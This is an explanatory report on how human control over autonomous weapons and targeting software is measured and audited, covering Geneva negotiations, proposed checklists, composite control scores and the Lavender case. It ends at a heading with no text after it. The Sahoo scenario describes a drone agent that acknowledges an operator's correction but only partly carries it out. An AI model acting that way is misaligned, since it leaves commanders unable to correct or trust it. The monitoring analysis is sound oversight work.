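# Measuring, documenting and auditing human control over weapons

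## What does it mean to measure human control over a weapon?

Many governments hold that a human must control the use of force, even when software finds the target or the weapon can attack by itself. Measuring that control means gathering evidence of how much of the decision a person actually made. In an invented example, an air force requires two officers to approve a strike on a warehouse that its software has marked as an ammunition store. The first officer opens the drone video, notices that it is nine hours old, asks for new footage, sees nobody near the building and approves. The second has already approved eleven recommendations that morning and approves this one as soon as it appears. For both officers, the log records only a name, a time and the word "approved".

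An investigator who has only the log cannot tell these officers apart. The first exercised control, while the second would have approved whatever appeared on the screen. The second officer's control was nominal, meaning that a human formally approves or supervises an attack but has no real influence on the outcome.

### The weapons and the steps to firing

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Defense Department uses a similar definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), which expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch use variations of the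 same idea, which covers systems that armed forces have had for decades. Critics of the US wording say it could even cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles.

The gap between activation and attack sets these weapons apart. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) write that the environment triggers the weapon, so the person who switches it on does not know the specific target, or exactly when and where it will strike.

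A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a human formally decides. The warehouse software is one. Real examples include Israel's Lavender and the US Project Maven. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists both as deployed.

A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must approve each attack. It has a human on the loop if it attacks unless a person stops it, as when a ship's gun fires automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor watches, ready to switch it off. An operator who does nothing therefore prevents the attack in the first case and allows it in the second.

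Soldiers call the sequence from finding a target to hitting it the kill chain. US doctrine divides it into six steps:

1. Find: a sensor or an analyst picks out something that may be a target.
2. Fix: the force pins down its location and tries to identify it.
3. Track: the force keeps watch on it as it moves or as people come and go.
4. Target: staff choose a weapon, check the law and their orders, and seek approval.
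5. Engage: the weapon fires.
6. Assess: the force works out what it hit.

Software can do some or all of the work at every step, and a human who is involved only at the fourth has to rely on the results of the first three. The first officer went back to step three by requesting a fresh drone pass. Anyone measuring control must also decide which human to measure. A typical strike by one small piloted drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS): a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides to attack.

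Whether a targeting program counts as decision support or an autonomous weapon depends on the quality of the human approval. A program that is decision support for an attentive officer in effect picks the targets itself when the second warehouse officer approves them with one keystroke. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object to labels such as "human in the loop" for a related reason. Some drones that circle and then dive onto a target can switch between human-approved and automatic attack during a mission, and software that only advises can still shape a decision to kill.

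Analysts disagree about how the official definitions should change. CSIS wants the US definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that picks targets and directs drones, as well as the drones themselves. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions.

### The legal duties that control serves

The purpose of human control over a weapon comes from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out the relevant duties most fully. The United States never ratified it but accepts the core of these duties as binding.

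Distinction requires an attacker to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive.

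These duties depend largely on what people knew, expected and did before the weapon struck, so the damage alone does not show whether anyone broke them. Judging control by results can therefore mislead. Even if the warehouse had held ammunition and nobody had died, the second officer would still have verified nothing, and may have failed in the duty of precaution if no one else had checked. If a family had slipped in unseen after the fresh drone pass, the first officer's strike would have killed civilians but might still have been lawful.

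A person using an autonomous weapon has to anticipate what it will do after release. Boulanin and colleagues derive a working standard from the law, under which the user must have enough control to be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in an attack and to limit those effects as the law requires. A soldier who releases a weapon over open sea for ten minutes can meet that standard without choosing the individual target. The standard is much harder to meet if the same weapon is released over a town for a day, and measuring the soldier's attentiveness at the moment of release would not distinguish the two cases.

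### Two official phrases

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members meet in Geneva. A draft text there now lists measures of control, and in November 2026 governments agreed to start developing rules. Many states and campaigners want "meaningful human control", meaning that a human decides on force with enough knowledge, time and power to refuse. The United States speaks of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Boulanin and colleagues read these and several rival wordings as recognising the same need for some human control in specific attacks, and say the disagreement is over how and when humans should exercise it.

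The two words suggest slightly different measurements, since "control" is about whether the person could steer or stop the attack and "judgment" is about whether the person weighed it. Neither phrase sets a threshold. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* notes that many people find "meaningful human control" vague, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says the American phrase has lacked a clear definition.

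The American phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the current known version in January 2023. The directive prohibits no type of weapon, as an article in Lawfare explains, though people often mistake it for a ban. It sets out when a system with a high degree of autonomy must pass an extra formal review before development.

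The directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. No new text appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the wording here is from the 2023 version.

### Process, knowledge and the power to change the outcome

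A measure of control can cover the process people followed, what the human knew, or whether the human could have changed the result. Each of these needs separate evidence.

Process covers what people did, including whether the required officers signed, whether a lawyer reviewed the strike, and whether anyone opened the video. Computers and paperwork capture such facts easily, and an outsider with access can check them one by one. In the warehouse case, both officers completed the only step that the log records.

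Knowledge covers what the person perceived and understood when deciding, such as what the building was, how old the pictures were, how often the software makes mistakes and who lived next door. Specialists in human performance call this situational awareness, which also includes a grasp of what is likely to happen next. A log does not contain this knowledge, though it can record what the screen displayed and therefore the most the person could have learned from that screen. The person may have missed half of it or known more from a phone call.

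The power to change the outcome is even harder to observe, because we have to work out whether an attack that went ahead would have stopped if the officer had refused. That depends on both machinery and people. If an automatic defence gives its operator eight seconds to cancel a shot, but the operator needs ten to read the display, the operator has no control over that shot even if the cancel button works perfectly. An operator with a working button and plenty of time still lacks this power if a superior reverses every refusal. The file on an approved strike contains no refusal to examine, so evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as timed trials of the abort command or what happened the last few times somebody refused.

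The US memorandum of June 2026 defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. This definition mostly describes the power to intervene. A system could meet it even if the operator had misunderstood the target.

Each of the three can exist without the others. The second warehouse officer followed the process and had the power to refuse, but knew nothing beyond the recommendation. A drone operator who sees a child run towards the building two seconds before impact knows the child is there but cannot act on that knowledge.

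### How an accurate indicator can mislead

An indicator is an observable quantity or fact that people use as evidence about the quality of control. A common candidate is decision time, the interval between a target appearing to the human and the human's decision. A computer can record it to the millisecond, but even an accurate time doesn't establish how much thought went into the decision. An officer who took forty seconds may have spent them studying the video or finishing a conversation. Another officer may take five seconds because she has watched the same site for three days.

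The override rate, the share of a system's recommendations or actions that humans reject or stop, has the same problem. A rate near zero can result from excellent software with careful reviewers or from poor software with reviewers who never look.

Some arithmetic makes the point exact. An observation is evidence of real review only so far as real review makes it more likely than nominal review does. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, says:

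odds of real review after the observation = odds before × (chance of the observation if the review was real ÷ chance of it if the review was nominal)

For the warehouse log, both chances are 1 because every approval produces the entry. Their ratio is therefore 1, so the entry does not change the odds. This would still be true if the log were more accurate or more secure.

Now suppose, with invented numbers, that the log also records whether the officer opened the video, and that 95% of real reviewers do so, compared with 60% of nominal ones, who click through out of habit. The ratio is about 1.6, so a record that the officer opened the video is weak evidence of a real review, raising an investigator's estimate from 50% to about 61%. A seeded test, in which supervisors slip a known false target into normal work, could better distinguish real reviewers from nominal ones. If real reviewers catch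 80% of false targets and nominal ones 10%, a catch raises the estimate from 50% to about 89%. But it is evidence of the officer's habits around the time of the test, and the officer may have been less careful when reviewing the strike under investigation.

The percentages above are invented, and finding the actual ones is the hardest practical problem. It requires a set of past reviews already sorted into real and nominal by some other means. Without that set, an investigator can measure an indicator precisely and still have to guess what it means.

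### Evidence from before, during and after an attack

Much of the evidence of human control predates the attack. Just Security describes control as a series of judgments by designers, commanders and operators, and argues that a commander's limits on area, time and type of target can matter more than a last-minute intervention. Boulanin and colleagues likewise treat limits on the weapon's use and operating environment as forms of control alongside human supervision. Evidence of these choices includes design documents, test results, training records, orders and legal reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires parties to the protocol to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. These records can show that control was possible, but not that a particular officer exercised it in a particular attack.

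The evidence closest to the decision comes from the attack itself: what the screen displayed, what the person typed or said, and when. Much of it is lost unless an engineer designed the system to store it, since nobody can reconstruct a display precisely from memory. An operator's fatigue or a poor interface may also leave little trace. Just Security warns that hidden uncertainty and limited override functions can make intervention "more symbolic than substantive", and an ordinary command log would record a symbolic intervention the same way as a real one.

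Evidence gathered after an attack includes interviews, damage assessments, satellite pictures and formal investigations. It can draw on everything that came earlier, but by then witnesses know how the attack ended and may have careers to protect.

A bill in the US Congress touches on all three periods. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would require realistic testing of autonomous systems, adequate monitoring data for the people controlling them, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's request cut the proposed budget of the office that would do the testing by two-thirds. In late October the Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute, was still pressing Congress, in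 *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to write strong safeguards into the act.

The near misses may be the most useful part of that repository. Investigations usually begin after someone dies who should not have, so they mostly cover attacks that went wrong. If the warehouse held ammunition and the street was empty, investigators are unlikely to ask the second officer what was on the screen.

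## Which checkable criteria have been proposed?

A reviewer with a checklist could ask both warehouse officers the same questions, whether or not anyone died in the strike. Campaigners, lawyers and diplomats have drafted several such lists since 2013, and in 2026 researchers published two formulas that score control as a single number. Some proposals are meant for assessing a weapon before it is fielded, others for assessing a particular attack. Few state clearly what would count as a failure.

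### Conditions for the weapon and its user

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, credit the British campaign group Article 36 with putting "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate from 2013. The group takes its name from the treaty provision on weapon reviews. Its 2016 briefing for the Geneva talks lists four elements:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
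- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use.
- A person judges and acts in time, and can still intervene.
- Someone is accountable to a certain standard.

The listed criteria apply to a machine, a person and an institution, so no single assessor could check them all. An engineer can test the machine's reliability, but accountability depends on whether a commander or a court would act afterwards.

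Many states already have to review new weapons for legality, and in 2017 Article 36 suggested that these reviews also evaluate whether a weapon gives its users the capacity for meaningful human control. A government's own reviewers would make this assessment before the weapon enters service. They might find, for instance, that the warehouse software never shows the age of its footage, and withhold approval until it does. They could not discover that an officer had stopped looking at the footage, because no officer would have used the system yet. Few governments publish such reviews, so outsiders usually could not check the result.

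*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) breaks control into five facets: awareness, weaponeering, context control, predictability and accountability. Weaponeering is the military term for matching a weapon and its settings to a target, and context control means limiting the circumstances in which the weapon operates. The facets depend on one another. The user relies on knowledge of the weapon and the target area to choose the weapon and set the limits, and then uses that knowledge and those limits to predict what will happen. Awareness can fail because the user doesn't understand the system, trusts it too much (automation bias), or knows too little about the surroundings. The scheme helps an investigator because a failure in an early facet undermines the later ones. For example, a well-chosen bomb does not make up for an officer approving a strike at once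 while knowing nothing about the building.

Boulanin and colleagues, in the SIPRI and ICRC study, describe three types of control. The first applies to the weapon itself, limiting its target types and its area and duration of operation, or requiring that it can be shut down. The second changes the environment, such as by using warnings or barriers to keep civilians out. The third relies on people who supervise the weapon and can intervene. Commanders apply these controls when planning and during the attack, and the controls are insufficient if the user still lacks the reasonable certainty the study requires.

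Adam Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, proposed a shorter test in 2019 with three factors: time, geography and discernment. Discernment is roughly how well the weapon tells lawful targets from everything else. An inspector can read the time and area off a mission order, which is enough to distinguish a weapon released over open sea for ten minutes from one released over a town for a day. Measuring discernment requires trials, and a weapon that discerns well in a desert may do badly in a market.

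### Levels of supervision

Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, takes a different route and ranks weapons by how person and program divide the work of choosing a target. Sharkey wrote the guidelines as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of academics and other experts. Amoroso and Tamburrini, also ICRAC members, use a slightly modified version of the scale:

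1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets, and a supervisor can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets with no further human involvement.

Sharkey calls level 1 the ideal, accepts level 2 if the person really deliberates, and rejects the rest. Sharkey argues from psychology that people thinking quickly and automatically tend to accept a suggestion and suppress doubt, while slow, deliberate thinking needs time and attention. At level 3 the program has already supplied an answer, so the person has less reason to look for contrary evidence. Sharkey cites an experiment by Mary Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators working at level 3 were significantly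 less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. Sharkey also worries about level 2 if the program ranks its suggestions, because people tend to take the top one.

The guidelines also set five conditions for a commander or operator in each attack: full awareness of the target area, the ability to notice and react to changes, active thought about the attack, enough time to deliberate, and a quick means of stopping it. Missing any of them counts as failure. Sharkey doesn't specify how many seconds are "enough", and how far decision times can be used to set a threshold is a separate problem.

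Amoroso and Tamburrini object that a single rule for every weapon will be too strict or too loose. Sharkey's verdict, if applied to every weapon, would rule out level 4 defences such as the American Phalanx, the Israeli Iron Dome and the German MANTIS, which shoot down incoming missiles or shells and which few people consider unlawful. They find the Dutch government's approach too loose because it places control in the planning stage, so a weapon could search for targets among civilians for hours without anyone being able to influence it.

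Their alternative makes levels 1 and 2 the default and lets states agree exceptions by treaty, written as "if-then" rules for particular weapons and uses. The conditions cover the mission, its location and how the weapon works. Level 3 might be acceptable against a fixed military target that humans chose in advance, or where a human confirms that no civilians are present. Level 4 might be acceptable for defending crewed vehicles and occupied sites. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making are all reasons for stricter control, and level 5 is never acceptable. A state would break a rule by using a weapon with less human control than the rule requires.

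This gives inspectors something fairly concrete to check, since design documents usually show the level at which a weapon works. But the level describes the arrangement between person and machine, which was the same for both warehouse officers. The software marked one building and each officer had to approve, which is level 3. Sharkey would reject that arrangement for both. Amoroso and Tamburrini probably would too, since software picked the building and nobody had confirmed that the area was free of civilians. Only Sharkey's condition of active thought would grade the officer who asked for new footage above the one who didn't, and that condition doesn't appear in any design document.

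### The measures in the Geneva text

Diplomats at the CCW have had to find criteria that armed forces would accept. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) worked from a draft that its Dutch chair kept revising. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the version of November 2024 would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". That prohibition does not appear in the version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). It describes such judgement and control as "needed" for compliance with the law, and lists measures that states "should" take:

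- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting target types, duration, area and number of engagements.
- The system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for instance through machine learning during the mission.
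- Users can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner, "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

Other parts of the draft call for legal reviews, testing with realistic simulations, training, steps against automation bias and understandable interfaces.

An inspector with the mission order could check the limits on duration, area and number of engagements in a few minutes, but no figures define "adequately", "significantly" and "timely". Because of the "and/or", a weapon with a self-destruct timer and no off switch could arguably satisfy the measure on deactivation. The state that uses the weapon makes every assessment, and it must keep "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents. At the September 2026 session, Pakistan's delegate stressed that "internal" was the operative word, according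 to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

In the same debate, Pakistan gave the clearest case for requiring weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A commander can judge an attack by its expected effects only if the weapon's behaviour is predictable and consistent, and nobody can investigate afterwards unless its actions are traceable and explainable. Russia, speaking earlier, had said that it did not understand what the terms meant or how anyone would apply them. A United Nations transcript of the 3 September debate shows that the chair's draft of that day kept the disputed wording and added clarification.

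The text changed several times in 2026. UNODA (2026), the website of the UN's disarmament office, lists versions from June, July and early September that preceded the final report. The group adopted that report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Human control was among the hardest points to agree on. In March the United States rejected the term and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. In a statement to the final session, published as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

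The compromise was "control and human judgement", in which "human" applies only to judgement. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. The chair presented the report a week later and said that it specifies how people exercise control and judgement and lists relevant measures, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria regretted that a few delegations had forced deletions and late changes, and Russia maintained that each state should choose its own forms of control.

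Before the adoption, Türkiye said that the phrase sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript. It also said that the measure on mission parameters allows autonomous functions within limits that a human authorised earlier. An inspector applying the measures to Türkiye would therefore have to settle what they require before checking whether Türkiye had met them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) treats the report as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, but says it understates the progress made.

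### A score equal to the weakest metric

None of these lists produces a number. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes one for military AI agents, meaning programs built on language models that interpret orders, make plans and use tools. The Control Quality Score runs from 0 to 1 throughout a mission and equals the lowest of six metrics:

| Metric | Formula | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
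| Interpretation | 1 − average distance between what operators meant and what the agent understood, across test instructions | 0.7 |
| Correction | actual change in behaviour after a correction ÷ intended change, divided by a target value and capped at 1 | 0.6 |
| Belief | 1 − largest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence in any key assessment ÷ maximum gap, never below 0 | 0.6 |
| Irreversibility | 1 − irreversible consequences so far ÷ budget, never below 0 | 0.3 |
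| Synchronisation | 1 − time since the last confirmed checkpoint ÷ maximum time, never below 0 | 0.5 |
| Swarm | share of agents that respond correctly and behave as ordered | 0.7 |

Each irreversible action uses up some of the budget that the commander sets. The system also runs seeded tests of each machine agent, sending it small, harmless corrections that look like ordinary orders to see whether it still obeys.

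The mission proceeds normally when the score is above 0.8. Between 0.6 and 0.8 the commander adds checkpoints and tests, and between 0.4 and 0.6 the agents may take only reversible actions. Between 0.2 and 0.4 the agents need explicit authorisation for every action, and below 0.2 they enter a predefined safe state. A score below 0.6 also triggers a mandatory review after the mission.

Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing:

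| Minute | Event | Interpretation | Correction | Belief | Irreversibility | Synchronisation | Swarm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mission starts | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| 23 | Enemy feeds in false sensor data | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 28 | One drone only partly obeys a correction | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
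| 33 | Commander resets that drone's beliefs | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 45 | Checkpoint confirmed | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.86 |

At minute 23, three drones accept the false data and become confident of a valuable target near the crossing. The commander disagrees and, at minute 28, orders all the drones to disregard it. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away. The score drops to 0.58, and the drones may then take only reversible actions. Five minutes later, the commander resets that drone's contested beliefs and has it rebuild them from sources the operator has verified. Normal operations resume at minute 45.

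Sahoo says the half-obeyed correction pushed the score down to 0.58, but that figure is the belief metric. The drone achieved 0.4 of the intended change, which gives a correction metric of 0.67 only if the target is 0.6. At the start of the mission, though, a measured value of 0.92 gives a metric of 0.92, which requires a target of 1. If the target were 1 throughout, the correction metric at minute 28 would be 0.40, and so would the whole score, at the edge of the band where every action needs authorisation. How serious the episode looks therefore depends on the target, which the paper never fixes.

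The irreversibility metric would have to rise from 0.71 to at least 0.86 to produce the final score. Consequences only accumulate, so this could happen only if the commander more than doubled the budget or reset the count. The framework lets commanders replenish a budget, but no such decision appears in the scenario. The formula also counts planned use of the budget as lost control. Drones that have used half their budget as intended score at most 0.5, which restricts them and triggers a review, even though the metric's own alert is set at 0.3.

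A larger objection is that the belief metric rises when the operator agrees with the machine. If the commander and all eight drones had believed the false data, the gap between their beliefs would have been zero and the score at minute 23 would have been 0.85, which counts as normal operations. A commander who accepts everything on the screen gets a perfect 1.0 for belief, and so would the officer who immediately approved the warehouse strike. The score mostly measures whether an agent follows its operator, which is worth knowing, but it is a poor measure of whether the operator is thinking.

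Sahoo sets the response bands and the minimum results for corrections, and procurement agencies would set the pass mark for interpretation. The mission is the only demonstration of the metrics. Sahoo acknowledges that all six need calibrating on data and that their demands on operators need checking against research on human performance. Sahoo also acknowledges that an enemy could feed in bad data to force the drones into restricted modes.

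### A weighted sum

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, add up scores instead. Their subject is cyber operations by states, but the five dimensions would apply to physical weapons too. An assessor gives each dimension a score between 0 and 1, multiplies it by its weight and adds the results:

| Dimension | Weight | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if |
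|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.25 | nobody documented the system's behaviour before deployment | documents cover its behaviour in all intended conditions |
| Predict | 0.25 | the user can't see how it will select targets | the user can list its possible targets in advance |
| Override | 0.30 | there is no way to abort | a designated operator can always abort |
| Time | 0.10 | actions are irreversible as soon as they become visible | hours pass before they are irreversible |
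| Audit | 0.10 | no log of its actions survives | a body outside the unit can review complete logs |

A weighted sum lets high scores on other dimensions make up for an operator's inability to abort. If a system scores 1 on every dimension except override, where it scores 0, its weighted sum is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.70, while its minimum score is 0. A system that scores 0.70 on every dimension has the same weighted sum, although its operator has some ability to abort and the first system's operator has none.

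Whether 0.70 is a pass depends on the target. Nayak and colleagues set the pass mark with the formula

pass mark = 0.70 × π + 0.30 × (1 − 1/R)

where π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target in the set is in fact civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. They choose R = 15, which no court has adopted. With π at 0.85 the pass mark is 0.875, and for purely civilian targets it rises to 0.98. The system with no means of aborting fails both. But if π is 0.60 the pass mark is exactly 0.70, and that system reaches it.

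Time has an even smaller weight. A system with full marks on everything except time, where it scores 0, gets 0.90 overall and passes at π = 0.85. Its operator has a working abort command but no time to use it, as with the automatic defence that gives its operator eight seconds when reading the display takes ten.

Nayak and colleagues point out that a system scoring 0.60 on override and 1 on everything else gets a total of 0.88 and passes, so they also require assessors to check each dimension separately. With R = 15, override has to reach about 0.93 and each of the others has to reach π. This separate check mostly determines whether a system passes, and the total adds little.

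Taking the minimum avoids hiding a fatal weakness but loses other information. A system that scores 0.58 on one metric and 1 on the rest gets the same result as one that scores 0.58 on all of them. Sahoo writes that the minimum captured the combined effect of the drone's false beliefs and its half-obeyed correction, but the score would have been 0.58 even if the drone had fully obeyed and only the belief gap had remained. The minimum also weights the metrics implicitly, because the choice of 0.6 or 1 as the target for corrections decides which metric is lowest.

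Nayak and colleagues chose the weights themselves and call them illustrative. They gave override the most weight because the EU AI Act and ICRC guidance both emphasise the ability to stop a system. They specified a panel of 8 to 15 experts to set the weights but did not convene it.

Eleven real cyber operations that governments or major security firms have attributed to states, from Stuxnet in 2010 to Volt Typhoon in 2024, scored between 0.19 and 0.66. The only system to pass was a hypothetical defensive one, at 0.91. As a check, three instances of a language model scored the same cases from short public summaries. Their scores were close to one another, but all three gave the hypothetical system 0.80 to 0.82, below the pass mark. Copies of one model are likely to share biases, so their agreement is weak evidence that human inspectors would agree.

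The scoring rule that matters most to an outsider is that the assessor uses the lower score when public reports don't cover a dimension. This favours Nayak and colleagues' finding that no real operation comes close to passing, although they describe it as working against that finding. A secretive state with careful operators could also score as badly as one with no controls, so the result partly measures how much a state discloses.

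### Documents, tests and judgement

The criteria in these proposals need different kinds of evidence:

| Criterion | Proposed by | What could settle it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, duration and targets | Boulanin and colleagues, Cook, GGE on LAWS | Document: orders and mission settings | No limit, or an attack outside it |
| Level of supervision | Sharkey, Amoroso and Tamburrini | Document: design file, plus logs if the weapon can switch modes | A lower level than the rule allows |
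| Legal review before use | Article 36, GGE on LAWS | Document, though a signature doesn't prove a careful review | No review, or an unresolved objection |
| Logs that outsiders can review | Nayak and colleagues | Document: the logs and the rules on access | Missing entries or no outside access |
| Abort command works in time | Article 36, Sharkey, GGE on LAWS | Test: timed trials with ordinary operators | The operator finishes after the weapon strikes |
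| Corrections change behaviour | Sahoo | Test: issue corrections and measure the response | The machine acknowledges and carries on |
| Predictability and discernment | Article 36, Kwik, Cook | Test: trials in the conditions of use | Frequent errors or unexpected targets |
| User understands the system | Kwik, GGE on LAWS | Test: examine the user on its limits | The user can't say when it goes wrong |
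| Effects "adequately" anticipated | GGE on LAWS | Judgement, with test results and planning documents | The user had no sound basis for the forecast |
| Enough time to deliberate | Sharkey | Judgement, with measured decision times | Nobody could have weighed the evidence in that time |
| Active thought about the target | Sharkey | Judgement, with interviews and display records | The person approved without considering alternatives |

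Both warehouse officers could pass every document check and every test in the table, since the same software, orders and training apply to both. They differ in the rows that need judgement, where the proposals use words such as "adequately" and "sufficient" without setting a threshold. Two honest inspectors could therefore disagree about the same officer.

Neither composite score has been tested with real operators. Sahoo's drones are hypothetical, and Nayak and colleagues graded past cyber operations from public reports. The lists rest mainly on legal and ethical argument, with some support from experiments such as Cummings's, which tested people on a missile interface and found a weakness in level 3 supervision as a whole. An inspector therefore has good reason to distrust level 3 supervision, but cannot tell from the experiment which approvals under it were careless.

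## What do decision times and override rates show?

Software can time every approval and count every refusal, so an inspector looking for careless approvals would probably ask for decision times and override rates first. But their meaning depends on definitions that the armed force usually sets for itself.

### When the clock runs and what counts as an override

Decision time depends on when the clock starts. Suppose the warehouse recommendation enters an officer's queue at 09:00. She opens it at 09:40 and approves it at 09:41, and the bomb lands at 10:05. Her decision time is 41 minutes if the clock starts when the recommendation enters the queue and one minute if it starts when she opens it. The shorter figure is the most time she could have spent studying it on screen before approving it. The 24 minutes between approval and impact also matter if she can still cancel the strike.

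An operator on the loop may make no recorded decision, so the useful measure is the time available to intervene, from the first warning to the last moment when a stop command would work.

The override rate depends on what counts as an override. If only refusals do, the count leaves out the first warehouse officer, who asked for new footage and then approved the strike, and any officer who chooses a smaller bomb or delays the strike until the street is empty. Counting only refusals therefore misses some of the best evidence of human control, but counting every change also includes trivial edits.

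The denominator of an override rate is the number of recommendations that people decide on, so the rate leaves out any low-ranked options that the software drops before anyone sees them. Reviewers cannot override the decision to drop those options. War on the Rocks (2026) describes AI as "shaping which choices appear at all".

### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known decision time comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served during the war in Gaza. According to these officers, the Lavender system rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

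A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant and handled dozens a day. He used the time to check that the person was male, sometimes by the person's voice, since the armed groups were thought to have no women in their military wings. A separate check covered expected civilian deaths.

According to Abraham, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand about two weeks into the war and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the lists. If the sample had 300 people, the margin of sampling error would be about 3 percentage points either way. At the sample's 10% error rate, 3,700 out of 37,000 people would be wrongly marked.

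The error rate could also change with the threshold, the rating at which someone became a target. B. said that the army lowered the threshold on days when it didn't have enough targets, and that broader definitions brought in police and civil defence workers. A sample taken at one threshold is weak evidence of the error rate at a lower one.

A longer look would not necessarily have helped, because checking that the target was male could not reveal the most common mistake. B. said this happened when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man, who would pass the check however long it took. The workload alone does not explain the speed, because fifty checks of 20 seconds take less than 17 minutes, and an officer without other pressing duties could have spent far longer on each.

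The Israeli army (IDF) rejects this account. In its reply to the Guardian, it describes the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denies using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm of each strike.

Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". This seems to conflict with the army's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a militant, but it does not show how long officers spent on reviews. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite later Washington Post reporting and consider the account of seconds-long decisions likely incorrect.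 They attribute the way the army used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Abraham has stood by the account of seconds-long decisions, saying in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that for many months the check of a target's sex was the only supervision apart from the limit on civilian deaths.

The army describes what its directives require, while Abraham's sources describe what they did, so both could be accurate if units skipped a required step. Access logs could help settle whether they did, since the logs should usually record someone opening the underlying intelligence before the approval if analysts examined each target independently.

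### A thousand targets a day

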